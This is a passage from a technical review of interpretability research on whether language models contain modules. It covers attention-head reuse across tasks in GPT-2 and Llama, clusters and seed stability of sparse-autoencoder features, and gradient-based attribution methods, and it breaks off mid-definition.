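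One head can also serve several functions. Its attention weights depend on the text, so it may move one kind of information in a news report and another in code.

GPT-2 small has only 156 components and can do far more than 156 things, so its components can't each be dedicated to a single task. A more realistic hope is that each performs a reusable step, like a subroutine, and that tasks combine these steps in different ways.

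### Do different tasks reuse the same heads?

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for steps that GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, reuses across two tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a flower to", where the right answer is "Anna". In the coloured-objects task, the prompt describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them.

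To find the circuits, the researchers ran the model on pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. They copied one head's output from one run into the other, holding the other heads fixed so that the copied output could directly affect only a chosen later part of the model. They started with the heads that directly affected the final scores and worked backwards to the heads that influenced those, and so on.

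Wang and colleagues had already described the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022, and the larger model has a similar one. Some heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to reduce the attention that later "mover" heads give to "Tom". The mover heads raise the score of whatever they attend to, so they copy "Anna". A negative mover head attends to "Tom" and lowers its score.

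The coloured-objects circuit also detects a repeated word (the object in the question) and ends with mover heads that copy the answer. Between these steps, "content gatherer" heads carry information about which object the question concerns. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The three content gatherers were only in the coloured-objects circuit, and the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the other.

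Shared heads might still do different things in the two tasks, so an intervention tested whether they worked together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Forcing these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes.

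The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to direct the heads at them. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. The inhibition heads are a better test because they act mainly through the mover heads. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads work as one mechanism in both tasks.

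The team also examined two less similar tasks, which were to complete a date range with a later year and to name a country's capital. Only 17% to 25% of the components in these circuits also appeared in the original two. However, about half the components in the new circuits were MLP blocks, which could not overlap because the search for the original circuits had covered only heads. Among heads alone, the overlap was higher. The original circuits contained three or four of the nine heads for dates and four of the seven for capitals. Some of these heads may therefore be useful for a wide range of tasks.

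Reuse of individual heads also seemed to decline in larger models. In a preliminary test, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each of the original tasks. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several XL heads behaved as mover heads in both tasks but were important in only one. A larger model may keep the same kinds of step but have more heads that can perform each one.

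### Counting, months and arithmetic

More closely related tasks might share more components. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. They removed components one at a time by replacing their outputs with averages from scrambled sequences, and kept those whose removal pushed performance below 80% of its original level.

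Several heads were important in all three circuits. The table gives the percentage by which removing each head reduced the model's preference for the next item over the last one in its input.

| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Links neighbouring members of a sequence | 33 | 34 | 73 |
| 7.11 | Brings information about recent members to the last token | 42 | 45 | 45 |
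| 9.1 | Favours the next member | 35 | 28 | 43 |

The first number in each label is the layer and the second is the head. The researchers tested head 4.4 with a prompt that contained months in order and numerals out of order. The head linked the months to one another but not the numerals, so it seems to respond to sequences and not just to similar words. The correct answer usually appeared only after the MLP block in layer 9, and removing that block cut performance by more than 90%.

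Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model. They then removed the heads in each sequence circuit and tested the model on arithmetic. When they removed the heads in the months circuit, the model failed every two-digit addition problem and 94% of subtraction problems, compared with 33% and 20% when they removed randomly chosen heads.

This might mean that the model uses the same mechanism to count through the months and to add numbers. But random heads are a weak comparison if the sequence heads matter to every task. The case for a shared counting mechanism would be stronger if the researchers had shown that the model could still name capital cities without its sequence heads.

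### Combining circuits

It might be possible to combine circuits if they consist of reusable parts. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this in a small transformer trained on ten operations that edit a string of symbols, such as reversing or repeating it. Their units were individual numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, so the study tests reuse within components more than reuse of whole components. For each operation, they trained a mask that kept as few of these numbers as possible and replaced the rest with averages.

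For most pairs of circuits, the units in both made up 20% to 30% of the units in either. That may be close to chance for the larger circuits. If two random selections each keep a share $p$ of the units, their expected overlap by this measure is roughly

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The largest circuit kept 39% of the units, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 24%. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, by 36% to 42%, but they performed relatively poorly on one another's tasks.

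Combining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could solve "echo", which repeats only the last symbol. A network that kept the units from both solved it 78% of the time. Combining the swap and reverse circuits raised accuracy on the shifting task to 33% but cut accuracy on reversal from 96% (for the reverse circuit alone) to 45%.

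Mondorf and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of some modularity. A simpler explanation is that the combined circuit contains more of the original network, which could already perform all ten operations. Adding the same number of random units to the repeat circuit would help to distinguish between these explanations. If that also produced a working echo circuit, the units from the reverse circuit would have been no more useful than random ones.

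### How many jobs does a head have?

These studies inferred the heads' roles from a few tasks, and a head may do something else on other text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small to look for other roles.

In each layer, they placed the twelve heads' 64-number vectors side by side and trained an SAE on the resulting 768 numbers. Each feature's direction $d_i$ therefore has twelve slices, one per head. The researchers used the length of each slice to estimate how much head $k$ contributes to feature $i$:

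$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

On inspection, the ten highest-scoring features were all closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. In another eight heads, all but one or two of the features were closely related, and four heads seemed to have exactly two roles. The remaining heads, 82% of the total, had a wider mixture.

The team checked one head, 10.2, without relying on the SAE. Its top features had suggested that it copied digits from earlier in the text and helped complete web addresses, so the team built a dataset for each task and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing head 10.2 did the most damage in both cases.

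The estimate could be too high or too low. Ten features are a small sample, so some of the 14 heads that seem to have a single role may have others that don't appear in the sample. The test for a single role may also have been too strict. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 tracked the topic of the text, but the head was counted as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated. It could equally be a general "context" head with one role.

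A mover head that copies names, colours and capital cities has three jobs if we describe it by content and one if we describe it by operation. It can therefore be a module for copying without being one for any subject or task. This helps reconcile the widespread polysemanticity in GPT-2 small with the reuse in GPT-2 Medium.

Some heads are more specialised than they first appear. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that look redundant, because both predict that a repeated phrase will continue as it did before. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly requires at least two matching tokens, while head 5.5 needs only one. When they altered real examples so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the predicted continuation fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

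### Functions spread across several heads

A function can also be spread across several heads. Kissane and colleagues found that several heads contributed to a feature for being inside a question that begins with "Which". Their survey looked only at the features that depend most on one head, so it would miss many such cases.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) calls this attention superposition. The paper breaks attention layers into smaller learned units that each move a particular kind of information between certain pairs of tokens. About 25% of these units were spread over several heads, and one head can also contain several units. Head 9.1 appears to be a "successor" head, and earlier work cited in the paper found that such heads also help with acronyms, copying and comparisons between numbers.

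A head's role can also depend on which other heads are present. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a method for learning which heads a task needs. The method found several sets of heads that were each sufficient for the same task but overlapped little. Finding one sufficient set therefore doesn't rule out others, and two tasks might appear to use different heads only because the search found a different set for each. However, the researchers could separate some functions by targeting groups of heads. They suppressed either instruction following or in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) without disrupting the other.

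### A shared algorithm or a general necessity?

If two tasks need the same head, they may share an algorithm, with the head performing the same step in both. But every task may need that head, just as a car's headlights and radio both need its battery. In that case, we learn little from the shared head about how the model performs either task.

The copy circuit in the string-editing model could fit either explanation. It was the smallest of the ten circuits, and most of it was also part of the others, perhaps because the other operations use copying as a step. But most of the activity in the copy circuit's output half was in the attention that reads from the input, and any operation on the string needs that information, whether or not it uses a copying algorithm.

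Li and Subramani argue that the studies by Merullo, Lan and Mondorf do not separate the two explanations. This seems right for the overlap figures, but Merullo and colleagues' intervention goes further because it tested a predicted interaction between heads. The missing control is cross-task ablation, which means removing one task's circuit and measuring how much performance drops on an unrelated task.

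Suppose that removing the heads shared by the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits cuts accuracy by 50 percentage points on both tasks. If accuracy on capital cities falls by only 5 points, the two original tasks probably share a specialised mechanism. If it also falls by 50, the heads probably support many tasks. Separately removing the circuit for capital cities would test for a double dissociation.

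Both explanations can be true of the same head. An induction head may perform the same pattern-matching step in every task that involves repeated text, which makes it a reusable part but a poor target for disrupting only one of those tasks. When Li and Subramani ran the cross-task control on newer models, most whole components did seem to be needed across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for six different tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

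## Do sparse-autoencoder features form modules, and are those modules in the network?

Most attention heads and MLP blocks seem to serve many tasks, so if a language model has modules, they may consist of smaller parts. SAE features are an obvious candidate because they usually have clearer meanings than neurons. But an SAE is a separate network from the model, so any groups among its features could come from the model, the text the researchers used, or the SAE itself.

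### Features that fire in the same documents

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for groups of features in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 12, with an average of 41 active on each token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired in each block. Two features counted as co-occurring if both fired in the same block, even if never on the same token.

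The researchers then scored the similarity of each pair of features. They tried five scores, and the one that worked best was the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\;p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of blocks in which features A and B fire, and $p_{AB}$ is the share in which both do. The product $p_A\,p_B$ is the share in which both would fire by chance, and the denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. Suppose A and B each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are unrelated, they will both fire in about 10 blocks, and $\phi$ will be about 0. If they both fire in 55 blocks, $\phi$ is 0.5.

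The researchers grouped the features with spectral clustering, the method that Filan and colleagues used on weights, and called the groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. All five similarity scores produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

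The clustering had not used the features' directions, so the team could test whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). The mutual information between the two groupings, which measures how much one helps predict the other, was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. In a second test, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy on new features was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions.

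These tests rule out chance, but even a weak match can score many standard deviations above chance. Suppose two methods each split 16,000 features into equal halves and agree on 65% of them, when chance would give 50%. Their mutual information would be about 1,000 standard deviations above the shuffled average, because with so many features every shuffle gives almost the same score.

The tests also don't show why the features fire together. A feature for curly brackets and a feature for the word "return" will often fire in the same blocks because programs contain both, whether or not the model uses the two together. Shared topics alone wouldn't explain why the features' directions are similar, though. Every code-related feature may include a little of a shared direction that means "this text is code". The lobe would then reflect something real in the activations, but it would be a shared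 label for code rather than a module that processes code.

Li and colleagues also found that features with similar directions tended to fire together. This tendency was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12, so the model's processing seems to strengthen it. However, the researchers did not remove any features, so the study does not show whether removing the code lobe would stop the model from writing code but leave its English intact. They also did not measure connections between the lobes, which could be dense even if few features are active at once.

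### Families and roles

Smaller groups of features may exist within a single topic. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for "feature families", each with a broad parent feature and several narrower children. They trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each embedding is a single vector that an OpenAI model produced to represent a whole abstract. The families therefore describe how the model represents abstracts, but provide little evidence about how it computes those representations.

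To find the families, the team counted how often each pair of features fired on the same abstract, adjusted for how common the features were, and discarded weak links. They kept the strongest links that connected the features without forming loops, and pointed each link from the more common feature (the parent) to the rarer one (the child). A typical family had five to seven features. In the smallest astrophysics dictionary, children fired with their parent about eleven times as often as with one another. Features in the same family fired together about five times as often as features in different families.

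Some of that contrast is inevitable, because the method puts features in the same family when they fire together. The contrast also shrank in larger dictionaries, which is more informative. With 3,072 features and 16 active at a time, the ratio of co-firing within families to co-firing between them was 5.1 for astrophysics and 8.4 for computer science. With 9,216 features and 64 active at a time, it was 2.0 and 1.8, so the same embeddings looked much less modular. One reason may be that more features fire together by chance when more are active.

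Groups of features can also reflect the tokens they respond to and little else. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) drew a graph for each of 2,048 features in GPT-2 small, linking tokens that appeared together near the feature's strongest activations. Clustering similar graphs produced groups for punctuation, code-like text and different languages. The researchers scored each clustering by purity, the share of features that had the same broad token type as most of their cluster. Clustering by graph scored 0.760, but clustering by a simple count of each feature's tokens scored 0.854.

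Clustering by direction scored 0.754, nearly as high as the graphs. Punctuation and other symbols were apparently the most common type of feature in each of the direction-based clusters. If so, 0.754 is just the share of such features in the sample, and random clusters would score about the same.

A feature's role in a circuit is closer to what a module should capture. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) merged similar features in SAE circuits into "supernodes". They measured similarity by how much the contexts in which one feature was most active would have to change to match another's. They then compressed several circuits for related behaviours and grouped the features that were repeatedly in the same supernode. In circuits that continue numbered sequences, one of these "modular feature groups" detected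 opening brackets. Another contained induction features, including one that fires on "03" when "02" appeared earlier.

To test the supernodes, the researchers gave a language model half of a supernode's features and asked it to describe what they had in common. The model then used that description to try to pick out another member from a mixed set. For circuits of 50 features, it succeeded 60% of the time with features from Gemma-2-2b, compared with 52% when the researchers grouped features by direction. With features from GPT-2 small, both methods scored 69%. The recurring groups are only case studies. Their features came from circuits, so they probably affect the output, but Cao and colleagues grouped them by the contexts they respond to and did not test the effect of removing a whole group.

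### What changes when the dictionary grows

When researchers train an SAE with more features, one broad feature may split into several narrower ones. In one Anthropic experiment, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded text. Such splitting is not necessarily harmless, because larger SAEs do more than show the same features in finer detail.

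In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units have no smaller parts). They tested for completeness by "stitching", or adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, they replaced the similar features in the smaller SAE with the new one.

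Larger SAEs had both kinds of feature. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever that feature was active. An SAE that lacks some features can hide a module or make it look incomplete. If the smallest SAE had no features for part of a function, an experimenter could remove every relevant feature it did have and the model might still perform the function.

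Stitching also showed that some features in larger SAEs each resembled several features in smaller ones. To find out whether these were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of an SAE's features, breaking each into a few simpler directions called meta-features. The original SAE had 49,152 features and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features, about four of which were active for each original feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

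The decompositions made enough sense that a language model, given descriptions of the meta-features, picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the Einstein feature probably contains more than these six meta-features.

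The sparsity penalty helps explain why SAEs learn combinations. Suppose the activation vector for "Einstein" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for scientists and one for Einstein himself. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction activates both at 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single combined feature, with direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, gives the same reconstruction with one activation of $\sqrt2$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room for the combined feature, training will tend to add it whether or not the network uses the combination as a unit.

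### How a dictionary can hide modules or create them

An example from Leask and colleagues shows how combined features could hide modules. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on each input. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active on each input.

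In the small SAE, switching off the three colour features removes colour and leaves shape intact, and switching off the three shape features does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation. In the larger SAE, every feature carries both colour and shape. Switching off the three "blue" features removes both the colour and the shape of blue objects. Removing colour from every object requires switching off all nine features, which also removes every shape. The network has two modules in both cases, but an experimenter using the larger SAE would not find them.

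Splitting can have the opposite effect and create modules that the network does not have. Suppose a network marks plural nouns along a single direction $d$ and uses that signal in the same way in news and fiction. A second direction, $c$, has a value of 1 in news and 0 in fiction. An SAE could then have two features that both write along $d$, with these activations:

$$f_{\text{news}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(d\cdot h + 10\,c\cdot h - 10), \qquad f_{\text{fiction}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(d\cdot h - 10\,c\cdot h)$$

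If the noun is plural, $d \cdot h$ is 1. The first feature is then 1 in news and 0 in fiction, and the second is 0 in news and 1 in fiction. Switching off the first feature therefore harms plurals only in news, and switching off the second harms them only in fiction. This apparent double dissociation comes from the SAE's encoder, which is not part of the network. The network has only one plural signal, and projecting out $d$ would harm plurals everywhere.

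*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, absorption, in which specific features take over from general ones. If the Einstein feature already includes the direction for scientists, the SAE does not need its general "scientist" feature to represent that name, so the general feature would fire for Curie and Darwin but not for Einstein. An experimenter who switched off the general feature would find that the model still treated Einstein as a scientist, and might conclude that it stores that fact in a separate module.

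Absorption would also interfere with the search for feature families, because that method relies on a parent firing alongside its children. A child that has absorbed its parent fires without it, so the method could miss the relationship.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a very large SAE does not reconstruct activations exactly. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, the actual activation vector is

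$$h = \hat h + e$$

where $e$ is the error, the part that no feature describes. The appendix to the study by Leask and colleagues gives the error for each of their GPT-2 small SAEs. "Loss recovered" in the table compares the model's predictions when it uses the reconstruction with its predictions when the activations are set to zero. A score of 100% means that the reconstruction works as well as the original activations, and 0% means that it works no better than zeros.

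| Features in the SAE | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The largest SAE has 128 times as many features as the smallest, but its squared error is still 42% as large. An SAE with 98% of the loss recovered could also be missing more functions than it seems, because the percentage is measured against a model ruined by setting a layer's residual stream to zero. If that raised the loss from 3 to 10, the missing 2% would be an increase of 0.14. Bushnaq and colleagues considered even an increase of 0.1 fairly large.

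The error $e$ could bias a modularity test in either direction. If two tasks share a computation and the SAE's features describe everything except that computation, the features for the two tasks would look separate because the shared part is in $e$. If $e$ contains part of a module for code, the model might still write some code after an experimenter switched off all the code features but left $e$ in place. The features would then seem less important to coding than they are.

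Leaving out $e$ causes a different problem, because the model then performs worse before the experimenter switches off any features, and some tasks may suffer more than others. A fair comparison would measure the effect of feature removals against a baseline that treats $e$ the same way, and would also report how much $e$ matters to each task.

### Features from a network that has learned nothing

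An SAE's features can look meaningful even if the network has not learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of them with random weights. In many settings, SAEs for the random models reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs for the trained ones, and their features got similar interpretability scores.

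A transformer with random weights still gives different words different activations, so an SAE trained on it can find a feature that responds to a particular word. An automatic test will give that feature a high score if its description makes its activations easy to predict, even though the feature reflects only the input. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely using random models as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

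The same problem could produce lobes. In a randomly initialised model, features for Python keywords would still fire in the same documents. Attention in such a model also mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, which might give all the features in a Python file a common component and make their directions more similar. Li and colleagues used shuffled labels and random directions as baselines, which do not test for this. An SAE trained on a randomly initialised Gemma-2-2b would be a much stronger baseline.

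Measures of interaction may be more informative here than interpretability scores. Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs to have sparse interactions and found a clear difference between trained and random Pythia models.

### Different seeds, different features

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Changing the seed also changed the features in other layers, in two other language models, and with different types of SAE.

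Researchers usually count two features from different dictionaries as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.7, but the details vary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a loose count, which only requires a similar direction somewhere in the other dictionary, and a strict count, in which each feature has at most one partner and the encoder directions must also match. Two studies can therefore report different percentages because they count matches differently.

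An SAE's random seed matters to modularity for the same reason that the choice of axes mattered in the two-neuron example. If the SAE's features are one arbitrary choice of directions within a subspace, the seed may determine whether they separate two functions or mix them.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens to many of the features that do not recur. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and the second group was smaller.

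The unstable features differed from seed to seed but occupied a similar subspace each time. The researchers conclude that the SAEs often represented the same region of activation space with different axes. But by their measure of effective dimension, the unstable features took up about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance.

The unstable features also seemed less important. They more often responded to word fragments or punctuation, while stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. The researchers removed random sets of each kind, taking four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely those fire. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstructions and the model's predictions.

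The most important features may be less likely to recur across seeds than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on five models whose activations vary mainly along a few directions. Between 47% and 63% of all features recurred across seeds, but only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features did. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 did not recur, and removing a single feature could raise perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 17%.

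Both findings could be true of the same model. Fifty features are 0.3% of a dictionary of 16,384, so the random samples that Gerasimov and colleagues removed would have contained very few of them. But the conflict complicates the search for modules by removing features, because that method picks out the features with the largest effects, which may be the ones that depend most on the seed.

### Can training make features consistent?

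Song and colleagues argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about seeds and should make consistency a standard test of SAEs. Their measure pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average similarity:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_j\rVert}$$

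Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are feature directions in the two dictionaries, $M$ is a way of pairing them, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The score is 1 if the dictionaries contain the same directions in any order. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input, scored about 0.80 on a language model's activations. Pairs of SAEs with high scores also tended to have features with similar descriptions.

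The score is the average similarity across features, not the share of features that recur. It would be 0.80 if 60% of the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5. This makes the result hard to compare with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. The two studies do disagree about the stability of TopK SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable than SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

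Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to favour TopK. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $k$ feature directions, and different combinations of $k$ features never produce the same vector. With enough suitable data, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the vectors perfectly must then have the same features, apart from order and scale. In an artificial test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for recovering the true directions, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

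The conditions are much harder to meet in a language model. SAEs do not reconstruct its activations perfectly, and nobody knows the right value of $k$. The theorem also requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of features. For the artificial test, that is $3 \times 560^2$, or 940,800. The SAEs did well with 50,000, so the theorem may require more data than SAEs need. But for a dictionary with thousands of features, it would be impossible to collect as many examples as the theorem requires.

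The choice of $k$ can make a large difference to how many features are stable across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and almost none when 256 were. Stability could also be predicted fairly well from six statistics of a single SAE, which takes less compute than training several. Given one stable and one unstable feature, these statistics would rank the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a ranking based only on how often the features fire.

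### Which groups deserve trust?

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever one suits the task. If a set of features helps a researcher detect malicious code, it may not matter that another seed would have produced a different set.

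The claim that a network has a code module is stronger because it is about the network and should not depend on one SAE. A group of features that reappears across seeds and dictionary sizes is therefore better evidence than a group found once. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the more reliable features by pooling features from several seeds, keeping the ones most likely to recur, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its features became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

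However, consistency across seeds is limited evidence. SAEs with different seeds share a sparsity penalty, so they may all combine "scientist" and "Einstein" in the same way. Features that reflect the wording of the input may also recur in every SAE, even those trained on a random network. Changing the dictionary's size is a better test for combinations, since larger dictionaries have more room for them. Comparison with a random network is a better test for features that the network's training did not create.

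Groups of features may be more stable across training seeds than the features in them. If SAEs trained with different seeds learn different axes within the same subspace, a lobe could keep its subspace and fire on the same kind of text while most of its features change. Li and colleagues report lobes for only one SAE, so their results don't show whether this happens. Matching lobes by their individual features could make them look less stable than they are, so it would be better to compare their subspaces and the documents on which they fire.

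Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects either. Two SAEs may have nearly identical directions for a feature but encoders that activate it on different inputs, as in the news and fiction example. Removing the feature would then have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests matched features by comparing how removing each one changes the model's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11. The paper suggests reporting that share alongside the number of pairs with similar directions. The share with similar effects is more relevant to claims about functional modules.

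## What happens when several units are tested on the same models and tasks?

Most of the evidence about heads, neurons and SAE features comes from separate studies with different models, tasks and tests, so it can't show which kind of unit is more specialised. Li and Subramani kept the models, tasks and tests the same and changed the unit. They compared whole components with MLP neurons in five language models, and repeated the tests with SAE features in one of them.

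The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, a version of each tuned to follow instructions, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. For each task, the researchers used 1,000 examples to find circuits and 200 others to test the effect of removing the circuits.

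### Scoring 200,000 neurons at once

The direct way to measure a unit's importance is activation patching, a version of which Merullo and colleagues used on attention heads. The experimenter pairs a clean prompt, such as "47 + 63 =", with a corrupted one that has the same form but a different answer, and copies the unit's activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. But each unit needs its own run of the model, which means more than 200,000 runs per example for neurons. A cheaper method estimates the effect of every unit from a single gradient calculation:

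$$\text{score}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the activations of unit $c$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes with the activation.

The estimate fails when that rate is unusual at the clean prompt. Suppose $L$ rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers $L$ by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the unit's estimated effect is zero.

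*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed a remedy called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends, usually five, of the two prompts' token vectors. If the activation takes the values 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 on the five blends, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

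Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one gradient calculation but changes how the gradient passes through the network's nonlinear parts. Many recent models use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$ in their MLP blocks, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. This function reaches its minimum at $x = -1.28$, where its gradient is zero but its value is −0.28. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, so the gradient there becomes 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 recovers the full −0.28. RelP also treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants.

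RelP has another rule for gated MLP blocks, where each neuron's activation is a product $uv$ of two quantities that the block computes from the stream. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient and adding the results gives $u \cdot v + v \cdot u = 2uv$, twice the correct total, so RelP halves the gradient there.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with real activation patching on the indirect-object task in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the simple gradient method. The paper did not compare RelP with EAP-IG in that test.

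### Consistency, necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani ranked the units separately for each example and kept the highest-scoring 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The circuit for the whole task, $S$, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the example circuits. They also tried other cut-offs, but the results below use these two unless stated otherwise.

They measured consistency by reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

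$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure necessity, they set the task's circuit to zero and compared the damage with that from removing a random set $R$ of the same size, drawn from outside the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{without } R) - \text{acc}(\text{without } S)}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

The specificity gap uses other tasks' circuits as the comparison. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, then

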